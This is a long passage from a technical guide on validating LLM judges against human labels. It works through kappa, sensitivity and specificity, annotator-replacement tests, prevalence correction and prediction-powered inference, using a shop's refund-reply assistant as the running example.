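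*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking people and LLM judges to select every label they consider reasonable, which it calls a response set. If 60% of labellers choose pass and 40% choose fail when limited to one label, they may be two groups with firm opinions, or they may all consider both labels reasonable. The paper proves that single labels can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one label fits.

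Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judges that agreed best with single labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In one task from an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, the judges rated whether comments were toxic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with single labels, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

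The 31% is the worst case and depends on an assumption about the human labellers. Guerdan and colleagues had people's single labels but not their response sets, so they estimated the sets by varying how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over a range taken from the judges' own answers. The experiments therefore show that relying on single labels can lead to choosing a bad judge, but not how often this happens in practice. When few labels were ambiguous in this way, the best method based on single labels did almost as well as using response sets.

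The paper first recommends telling labellers what to do when two labels seem reasonable, which is the easiest of its recommendations to follow and suits the shop best. The guide could say, "If the policy supports either verdict, choose *unclear*", and the judge would need the same option. The shop could then decide whether to count unclear replies as fails. Where no such rule is possible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting response sets and comparing how often people and the judge include each label. A team that already has single labels can collect both single labels and response sets for a small subset, and 100 items were enough to come close to the result with full response sets. If only single labels are available, the team should compare the judge's distribution of answers with the spread of human labels, not just with the majority label.

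If the pilot produces one or two unclear replies, the manager can decide how to label them. If it produces ten, the team should revise the criterion, and perhaps the returns policy too.

### Keeping the measuring part untouched

The same gold-set items can't safely be used both to improve a judge's prompt and to measure the judge. A guide by Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring LLM applications, shows how easily the two uses get mixed up. In its example, a judge decides whether a support conversation was escalated to a human, and gets 34 of 35 labelled conversations right. In the one it gets wrong, the customer threatens to email the company's CEO but declines an offer to escalate. This counts as an escalation under one rule in the judge's prompt but not under another.

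Finding that conflict is a good use of human labels. But the guide then recommends editing the prompt and rerunning it on the same conversations to confirm that the error is gone. It probably will be, because someone rewrote the prompt with that conversation in mind, so the rerun is weak evidence of how well the prompt will work on other ambiguous conversations.

Even without such targeted edits, trying many prompts on the same items inflates the best score. Suppose the shop tests 20 prompts on the same 50 failures, and every prompt has a true specificity of 0.70. If their errors were independent, the best-scoring prompt would catch about 41 failures, for a measured specificity of 0.82. Similar prompts tend to make the same errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would still raise the score of the prompt the team chose.

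Every decision made with the help of labels uses some of them up. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), which studies how to combine several judges, divides the available labels into separate blocks:

`all labels = labels for shortlisting judges + labels for fitting the combination rule + labels for choosing the winner`

Its experiments also keep another block to test the final choice. The shop has one judge and no combination rule, so two parts are enough. The labels for improving the prompt come from older replies, because splitting the 500 in half would leave only 25 failures for measurement. That part can contain as many failures as the team likes, because nobody will calculate a rate from it. Any labelled examples in the judge prompt should also come from that part. Near-identical questions and messages from the same customer should not appear in both parts.

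A tool's hold-out setting doesn't guarantee this separation. AI Eval's 70/30 option scores the judge against a random 30% of the labels, but it draws from the same pool each time, so the sample may include replies that someone studied while editing the prompt. The tool does show how many times a team has validated a judge, which helps readers spot one that the team kept testing until it passed. If the shop's judge does badly on the 500 replies and the team rewrites the prompt in response, the next measurement needs newly labelled replies, because the original 500 have now influenced the prompt.

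### When labels go out of date

Suppose the shop starts accepting opened headphones on 1 January. The reply that promised a refund was wrong in December but would be correct under the new policy. If the judge receives the new policy while the gold set still has the old label, a correct verdict will count as a mistake. The shop should store the policy version with each label, and relabel the replies about opened goods before using them with the new policy. The old labels remain valid for testing the judge with the old policy.

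AI Eval marks a judge's validation as out of date after 30 days by default, or sooner if the judge's model or prompt changes. A new policy that reaches the judge as part of the test item changes neither, so someone at the shop has to notice that the judge may need to be validated again.

When the shop releases a new version of the assistant, the old labels are still correct, but the 50 failures all come from the old version. The new version may make different mistakes, which the judge may be better or worse at catching. Shankar and colleagues note that people may have to grade again, or rethink their criteria, whenever the outputs change. The shop should label a random sample of the new version's replies before relying on the judge's specificity for that version.

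## Measuring how well the judge agrees with people

Once people have labelled the gold set, the team can compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a smaller gold set than the shop's, with a higher share of failures. Suppose people pass 150 of 200 replies and fail 50. The judge passes 135 of the 150 replies that people passed and 15 of the 50 that they failed.

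| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| People fail | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The judge and the people give the same verdict on 135 + 35 = 170 replies, so their raw agreement is 85%.

Some of these matches would happen by luck. The people and the judge each pass 75% of the replies. Two raters who passed replies at random at that rate would both pass 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of them and both fail 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so chance agreement is 0.625. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieves:

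`kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.60`

The judge's sensitivity, the share of good replies it passes, is 135/150 = 0.90. Its specificity, the share of bad replies it fails, is 35/50 = 0.70.

### What each number leaves out

A judge that passed every reply would agree with people on 150 of the 200 replies, or 75%. Its agreement would be only ten points below the real judge's, although it would catch no failures. Its kappa would be 0, because chance agreement would also be 75%.

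Raw agreement is even less informative for the shop's own gold set, where people fail only 50 of 500 replies. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge passes 405 of the 450 good replies and 15 of the 50 bad ones, so it agrees with people 88% of the time. A judge that passed everything would agree with them 90% of the time, so a team that chose by agreement would pick it even though it catches no bad replies.

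Kappa prevents that mistake, but it depends on how common failures are. If a judge passes 90% of the replies that people pass and fails 70% of the replies that people fail, its kappa is 0.60 when people fail a quarter of the replies, 0.47 when they fail 10%, and 0.18 when they fail 2%. Kappas from gold sets with different failure rates are therefore not comparable.

This is one reason to treat fixed cut-offs for kappa as conventions. A common scale from Landis and Koch (1977) labels values up to 0.20 slight, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. On this scale, the same judge's agreement is moderate or slight depending on the gold set. If the judge passed one more good reply in the set of 200, its kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.61 and its label would change from moderate to substantial. The scale also doesn't account for how much harm a missed failure does.

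Kappa combines both kinds of error into one number, so it can't show whether a judge is lenient or strict. The first three judges in this table all agree with people on 85% of the 200 replies:

| Judge | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 135 of 150 | 15 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Lenient | 150 of 150 | 30 of 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 90% |
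| Strict | 120 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Passes everything | 150 of 150 | 50 of 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The strict judge has the highest kappa and would be the best choice for finding every bad reply. But its pass rate is 15 points below the human rate of 75%. The original judge matches the human pass rate only because its 15 undeserved passes and 15 undeserved fails cancel out.

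Sensitivity and specificity show the direction of the errors, and they don't change just because failures become rarer. But they don't show how often a fail verdict is correct. In the set of 200, the judge fails 50 replies, 35 of them correctly. In the shop's set of 500, it fails 80, again 35 of them correctly, so a developer who read the failed replies would find nothing wrong with more than half. The simplest solution is to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate all of these measures.

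### Why Norman and colleagues found such low kappas

Norman and colleagues measured both raw agreement and kappa for their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, which would make 85% a much weaker result than it sounds.

The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because each label can be A, B or a tie. With 85% agreement, that gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. For kappa to be 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%. The judge and the people would then both have to choose one particular label more than 80% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe the three labels as balanced. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement. If two raters use each label at the same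 rate as each other, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are evenly split.

A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. The kappa appears to include them, since the paper describes only the raw figure as excluding ties and its appendix lists "Tie" among the MT-Bench labels. For example, if people call 20% of pairs a tie, and the judge never does but matches them on 85% of the rest, then agreement over all pairs is 68%, chance agreement is 40% and kappa is 0.47.

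Two other results fit this explanation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that human experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, on a sample of MT-Bench that included ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties and a chance agreement of about 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels on 95.6% of items. That should give a kappa of 0.91, and the published value is 0.90.

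The low kappas on MT-Bench are therefore not evidence that the judges were mostly guessing. They are close to the kappa between human experts, though the samples differ. The paper's advice to report kappa is still good, as long as a team calculates it on the same items as the raw agreement.

The differences between benchmarks are more useful for choosing a judge. The best and worst judges were only 0.14 apart in kappa on MT-Bench, but kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three benchmarks. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two contrasting benchmarks. This can narrow the candidates, but the shop's own gold set is better evidence of how well a judge applies the returns policy.

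### High agreement, few failures caught

The study of feedback on student programs shows how badly raw agreement can mislead when failures are rare. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. Researchers at the National University of Singapore had the 14 judges also write the feedback, and experts labelled what six of them wrote. The experts found about 7.5% of this feedback invalid because it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

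A judge that passed 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.24. A judge that passed everything would agree with them 92.5% of the time. Most of the 14 judges caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but passing only 83.8% of the valid feedback. These rates give an agreement of about 82% and a kappa of 0.22. Both are lower than for the judge that passed 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback, even though Gemini caught more than twice as much invalid feedback. A high rank on a public chatbot leaderboard did not guarantee that a model would catch invalid feedback.

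The shop can't assume that its judge is free of this leniency, even though its task is easier and the Singapore judges were models from 2025 or earlier. Those judges had to work out from the code and the failing tests what the student had done wrong and whether the suggested fix would work, whereas the shop's judge has the policy in its prompt. Leniency makes the assistant look good, so nobody is likely to investigate it unless the gold set contains enough failures to expose it.

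### Testing whether a judge could replace a labeller

None of these measures shows how good is good enough. People disagree with each other, so even a careful person wouldn't match every label in the gold set. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test checks whether the judge would be an acceptable substitute for one more human labeller. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The steps are:

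1. Leave out one person and use the other people's labels as the reference.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the others who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
3. Find the fraction of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and the fraction on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Items with equal shares count towards both fractions.
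4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's fraction is significantly higher than the person's fraction minus a margin, ε. If it is, the judge wins against that person.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The margin accounts for a judge costing less than human labellers. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert labellers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

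Suppose the shop finds a third labeller, and all three people label 100 replies. When the team leaves out the returns manager, the judge and the manager match the other two people equally well on 80 replies. The judge does better on 8 and the manager on 12, so the fractions of replies on which each does at least as well as the other are 0.88 for the judge and 0.92 for the manager. Although the judge did slightly worse, it wins with a margin of 0.2 (p < 0.001) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09).

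Passing therefore means only that the judge is not worse than a person by more than the margin. The margin is largest for experts because they cost the most, even though their labels are the ones a team would least like to lose. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, but the shop should choose its margin before it sees the results.

The basic test also has a serious weakness when failures are rare. If the three people agree on every reply and fail ten of the 100, a judge that passes every reply is only 0.10 behind each person, so it wins against all three when the margin is set to 0.2.

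Something similar happened with SummEval, a dataset of summaries that people had rated on four qualities. The raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test for consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and the shop would need to use it.

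The test's results also depend on the criterion. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when they judged colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. The shop would have to test its judge separately on policy agreement and helpfulness.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures agreement among the three using Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement is unlikely to have grown by more than a set margin, 10% by default. A judge that marked every item as a pass would fail this test. If three people always agreed and labeled 10% of items as failures, replacing one person's labels with the judge's would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.46.

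Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. One image dataset also had known correct labels, which people had matched 94% of the time. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works, although it comes from a single dataset with clear answers. The test is unsuitable when people barely agree, because even random labels can pass if human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2.

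### Comparing 54 judges with human raters

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) also measured judges against how much people disagree with each other. Three people and 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between two people was 0.801.

The researchers first required each judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges did. Correlation isn't enough on its own, because a judge that scored every answer 0.3 points too low could still have a nearly perfect correlation. They then took each judge's average kappa with the three people, subtracted the average kappa between the people, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the human kappas. They called the 23 judges with a result between −1 and 1 "human-like" and the four with a result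 above 1 "super-consistent".

These categories are too fragile to base a choice on. The standard deviation comes from just three numbers, one for each pair of people. A judge with a kappa of 0.804 counts as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, is only human-like. Llama 3.1 405B's kappa of 0.790 is below the human average, but its score is positive, which the published formula doesn't allow.

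The kappas themselves are more informative. The highest in Judge's Verdict was 0.813, for Mixtral 8x22B, so the best judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the same model came last of 21 on JudgeBench in the study by Norman and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.271. On JudgeBench a judge has to work out which of two answers is correct, whereas in Judge's Verdict it had a reference answer. The shop's task is more like the one in Judge's Verdict.

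### How one team chose its judge

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compared three models to choose a judge for a benchmark in which AI agents answer questions about US law (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Research Bench*). Lawyers had written a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each question, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. Three attorneys and the three models each graded 341 criteria, drawn from 45 answers to 15 questions. The attorneys' majority verdict served as the correct label, and it was a pass for 67.7% of the criteria.

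| Judge | Pass rate | Undeserved passes | Undeserved fails | Agreement with majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 87.4% | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 87.4% | 0.726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 86.5% | 0.708 |

Gemini had the highest kappa, but the researchers chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more evenly balanced and its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. The differences in kappa are too small to matter with only 341 criteria, so it made sense to look at the types of error instead.

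Undeserved fails are especially harmful in this benchmark because a single one makes a correct answer count as wrong. The table gives percentages of all 341 criteria. Of the criteria the attorneys passed, GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 10% and Gemini about 14%. If these errors were independent, a correct answer with nine criteria would pass 38% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 25% with Gemini. The errors must cluster in certain answers, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys on 86.7% of whole answers. A team that fails an answer for missing one criterion should compare candidate judges on whole answers as well as on single criteria.

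However, GPT-5.4 wrongly passed about 17% of the criteria that the attorneys failed, compared with 9% for Gemini. For a benchmark that ranks models, a nearly correct pass rate may matter more than these errors. If the shop mainly wanted to find false promises of refunds, a judge that wrongly passes fewer answers, as Gemini did, would be better.

Drozdov and colleagues also report that all three judges exceeded the human level of agreement (83.4%, kappa 0.644). The caption of their results table describes this level as agreement between pairs of attorneys, but the main text describes it as agreement with the majority. If the caption is right, the comparison favours the judges, because a majority of three people makes fewer mistakes than one person and is therefore easier to agree with.

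We can estimate the size of this advantage by assuming that the attorneys' mistakes were independent. Agreement of 83.4% between pairs would then mean that each attorney was right about 91% of the time. A fourth attorney of the same quality would agree with the majority on about 89% of the criteria, slightly more than any of the three judges did. The judges therefore seem to be nearly as good as another attorney.

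### Can a judge exceed human agreement?

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from this and similar studies that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of human agreement on subjective tasks.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested such claims in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using three software engineering datasets with three to nine human ratings per item. In one dataset, people had rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a change to the code. On the half of the notes where people disagreed most, GPT-4's alpha with the median human rating was 0.63. When the researchers held out each person in turn and compared that person with the median of the others, alpha was 0.57, and the difference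 from GPT-4 was small enough to be due to chance. The alpha between people was only 0.40, so comparing GPT-4 with that figure would have made it look clearly better than the human raters.

Selecting the items on which people disagree also makes a judge look misleadingly good compared with people, because the selection guarantees that those people agree poorly with each other but doesn't depend on the judge's ratings. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to beat the human raters by 0.43. The researchers then put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two people's ratings to decide which summaries were disputed. That person also seemed to beat the others, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python.

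Over all items, the best judge from each original study agreed with the pooled ratings less well than a held-out person did, though the gap on code readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. The ratings were on five-point scales for qualities such as conciseness, and models may use these scales differently from people. The results therefore don't rule out better agreement on a narrow yes-or-no question.

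A judge can be more accurate than a person if something other than that person's opinion determines the right answer. The image dataset in the AltRA-Test study had such answers, and some models matched them at least as often as people did. For the shop, the returns policy determines the right answer. If the judge correctly fails a reply because the customer had opened the headphones, and the labeller overlooked that detail, the label is wrong and agreement with the labels understates the judge's accuracy.

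Questions of taste have no such check. A judge that agrees with the majority more closely than a typical person does may only be reproducing the most common opinion and ignoring reasonable minority views. Han and colleagues do not determine which explanation applies to their four super-consistent judges.

To find out how often the judge is right and the label wrong, the shop can have the manager recheck the 30 replies in the gold set of 200 on which the two differ. The manager should see these replies without either verdict, mixed with some on which the judge and the labeller agreed. If the manager rechecked only the disagreements, every corrected label would count in the judge's favour, while mistakes shared by the judge and the labeller would stay in the gold set.

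## Correcting the score and stating its uncertainty

Once the shop knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the 84% on its dashboard. *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) presented the method for estimating how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval for the corrected score.

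### From the raw rate to the corrected rate

The judge's passes include good replies that it rightly passed and bad replies that it wrongly passed. If θ is the share of replies that people would pass, then

`raw rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)`

In the gold set of 200, the judge's sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity 0.70. The equation becomes 0.84 = 0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ), so θ = 0.90. Solving it in general gives the correction:

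`corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)`

Counting replies confirms the result. If 900 of the 1,000 replies are good and 100 are bad, the judge passes 810 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones, for a total of 840 passes.

The raw rate is too low here because most replies are good. The judge wrongly fails only 10% of the good replies, but that is 90 replies, compared with 30 bad replies that it wrongly passes. At a true rate of 75% the two kinds of error would cancel out, and below that the raw rate would be too high. With this judge, a true difference of ten points between two assistants would appear as a difference of six points in their raw rates.

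The denominator of the correction is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad replies equally often, in which case the score can't be corrected. The shop's judge has a J of 0.60, and dividing by 0.60 makes any error in the numerator two thirds larger. A worse judge has a smaller J, which enlarges the error further and makes the correction less stable.

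The formula can also give an impossible answer. A raw rate of 92% would become 103%, because a judge that passes only 90% of good replies should not pass 92% of all replies. Lee and colleagues' code caps such results at 100%. The team should still check whether chance could explain the result, or whether the judge scores the test replies differently from those in the gold set.

### The interval

The corrected rate depends on three measured rates, each with its own sampling error. Lee and colleagues combine them like this:

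`variance = [raw × (1 − raw) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²`

Here θ is the corrected rate, n is the number of judged replies, m₀ is the number of gold replies that people failed, and m₁ is the number they passed. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. This interval works poorly with small samples, so Lee and colleagues first add one right and one wrong verdict to each gold group, add about two passes and two fails to the test set, and shift the centre slightly.

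For the shop, the adjusted specificity is 36/52 = 0.692, the adjusted sensitivity is 136/152 = 0.895 and the adjusted raw rate is 0.839. The interval is 0.906 ± 0.087, or about 0.82 to 0.99. An interval that ignores the judge's errors would be 0.84 ± 0.023, or 0.82 to 0.86, which doesn't contain the corrected rate of 0.90. Judging more replies would narrow that interval but wouldn't remove its bias.

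About three quarters of the variance comes from the sensitivity, a fifth from the 1,000 test replies and a twentieth from the specificity. The specificity contributes little because it affects only the bad replies, which are one in ten, even though it is the least certain of the three rates because it was estimated from 50 replies. Judging a million replies instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only from 8.7 to 7.8 points.

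Lee and colleagues also give an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between good and bad items to make the interval as short as possible. For this judge and 200 labels, the rule gives about 150 good replies and 50 bad ones, the same split as in the gold set. A team that mainly wants to know how many failures its judge misses would need more bad replies.

The method also works for more than two labels, with a table of error rates in place of sensitivity and specificity. If the shop added "unclear" as a third label, it would have to estimate six error rates, some of them from very few replies.

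### How the correction does in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as the shop's judge, along with 1,000 test items and a gold set of 100 good and 100 bad items. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. At all but a few of these rates, the naive 95% interval almost never contained the true rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every rate. But the simulated judge made its errors at random with fixed probabilities, so the result confirms the arithmetic and provides little evidence about real judges.

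Their second test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers estimated how often each of six older models won, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a random tenth of the human votes as the gold set. Over 100 random splits, the raw win rates were wrong for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average. The test also favoured the correction, because the gold and test sets came from the same comparisons.

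The correction removes the error on average, but it adds noise to each score, which sometimes outweighs the benefit. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never ranked the six models correctly, while the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the correction lowered the share of correct rankings from 86% to 46%. It helped GPT-4.1 only when the gold set grew to 40% of the votes, where 75% of rankings were correct with the correction and 61% without it.

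Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that epidemiologists have known about this trade-off for years. If the shop's true rate were 80%, the raw rate would be about 78%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The corrected rate would be right on average but have a standard error of 4.5 points, so the raw rate would usually be closer. At a true rate of 90%, the raw rate would be six points too low, a large enough bias to justify the noise that the correction adds.

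### Whether the judge was worth using

The correction used 200 human labels. The shop could instead have asked people to grade 200 random replies and reported the share they passed, without using the judge. If the true pass rate were 90%, the margin would be ±4.2 points, and the interval would be half as wide as the corrected one.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the labels alone. They assume that the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs and that the gold set is large and has the same share of good outputs as the test set. The judge then wins if

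`θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] / J²`

For the shop, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.28. A judge with these error rates would fail the condition at every true rate. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies needs an accuracy above 85% to beat the labels even at the most favorable true rate, and about 93% when the true rate is 90%. The required accuracy is higher at 90% because human labels alone are precise when nearly all replies pass.

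The researchers used Chatbot Arena votes to place seven judges on this scale, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues report on their conference poster that none was accurate enough. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini met the condition for some true rates, so whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on the task.

This comparison slightly understates the value of judges, because Rogan and Gladen's formula doesn't use all the information in the gold set. A random gold set directly shows how often people pass replies, but the formula uses it only to measure the judge. A better method would use the labels for both purposes. Still, Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model is right, no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however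 many outputs the judge grades.

The shop meets that condition, since at a true rate of 90% its judge would agree with people on 88% of replies. The exact limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

`largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)`

For the shop, ρ² is 0.24 and the gain is at most 1.3. With unlimited judging, 200 labels would give about the same precision as 264 labels without the judge. High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. A judge that passed a random 90% of replies would have the right pass rate and agree with people 82% of the time, but it would add no information to the labels.

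In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the proof applies to any model. A larger gain is possible on tasks where judging is much easier than answering. The shop's judge has the policy in its prompt, so a better judge may be possible. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95 could bring the gain up to 4.5.

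A judge that does little to improve the estimate of the overall rate may still help find individual bad replies, and it can grade a new version before anyone has labelled its output.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a method from 2023 that combines labels and verdicts more efficiently. It measures the judge's average error on the gold set and subtracts it from the raw rate:

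`PPI estimate = raw rate − (judge's pass rate on gold set − people's pass rate on gold set)`

Suppose the shop labels 200 random replies. People pass 178 of them (89%) and the judge passes 164 (82%). The judge's rate is seven points too low, so PPI raises the raw 84% to 91%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

`PPI++ estimate = people's rate on gold set + λ × (raw rate − judge's rate on gold set)`

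With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the judge's scores have no effect. The software chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. For the shop, that λ would be about 0.33, so the estimate is 89% plus a third of the two-point difference between 84% and 82%, which is 89.7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a random gold set and large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's method for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. They also prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the highest precision possible. Their formulas give these margins for the shop, with a true rate of 90%, 200 random labels and 1,000 other replies that only the judge has graded:

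| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan and Gladen | ±8.3 points |
| PPI | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 points |

Ordinary PPI does worse than the labels alone, because it trusts this judge too much. PPI++ does better, but only by half a point.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes, for three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each. A random 10% of the votes served as the gold set, and the judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96, out of a possible 100, with Rogan and Gladen's method. It isn't clear that either judge helped, though the paper presents this as a success for PPI++, because the 41 to 49 human votes in the gold set alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. Both judges predicted the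 Arena votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

### What has to stay the same

PPI and PPI++ need a gold set that represents the test set, including its share of failures. The gold set of 200 has 50 failures, or 25%, but people would fail only about 10% of the 1,000 test replies. The judge and the people both passed 75% of the gold set, so PPI's correction is zero and the score stays at 84%. PPI++ lowers the estimate to about 80%, even further from the roughly 90% that people would pass.

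Rogan and Gladen's method still gives 90%, because it measures the judge separately on good and bad replies and doesn't use the ratio of good to bad. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the test set's true rate at 50% and varied the gold set's true rate from 25% to 75%. Their estimator was the only one of five that stayed correct on average across that range.

Their method relies instead on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. Suppose the shop collected its 50 failures from customer complaints, which tend to be about blatant mistakes. If the judge catches 70% of those but only half of ordinary failures, a raw rate of 84% means a true rate of 85%, and the corrected 90% is five points too high. If the judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of questions than others, its overall error rates also change when the mix of questions changes.

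For a single version of the assistant, it is better to label a random sample of its replies and correct the judge's score with PPI++. Rogan and Gladen's method is for a gold set whose share of failures differs from that of the replies being scored, provided the team has good reason to believe the judge errs at the same rates on both sets.

### Reusing a gold set for later releases

PPI measures the judge's error on one version's replies, so a new version needs new labels. With Rogan and Gladen's method, a team can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every later release without new labels, but only if each version's replies are equally hard for the judge to grade.

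Suppose the next version of the shop's assistant makes subtler mistakes and the judge catches only half of them, while the true rate stays at 90%. The raw rate rises to 86%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 93%. The dashboard would show a three-point improvement even though the assistant is no better.

Fiedler gives a real example in which correcting two models' scores with one shared gold set made the comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded Gemma's actual lead.

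Rogan and Gladen's method still didn't give a useful estimate when each model had its own gold set. Its interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, also with separate gold sets, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points didn't include the true difference.

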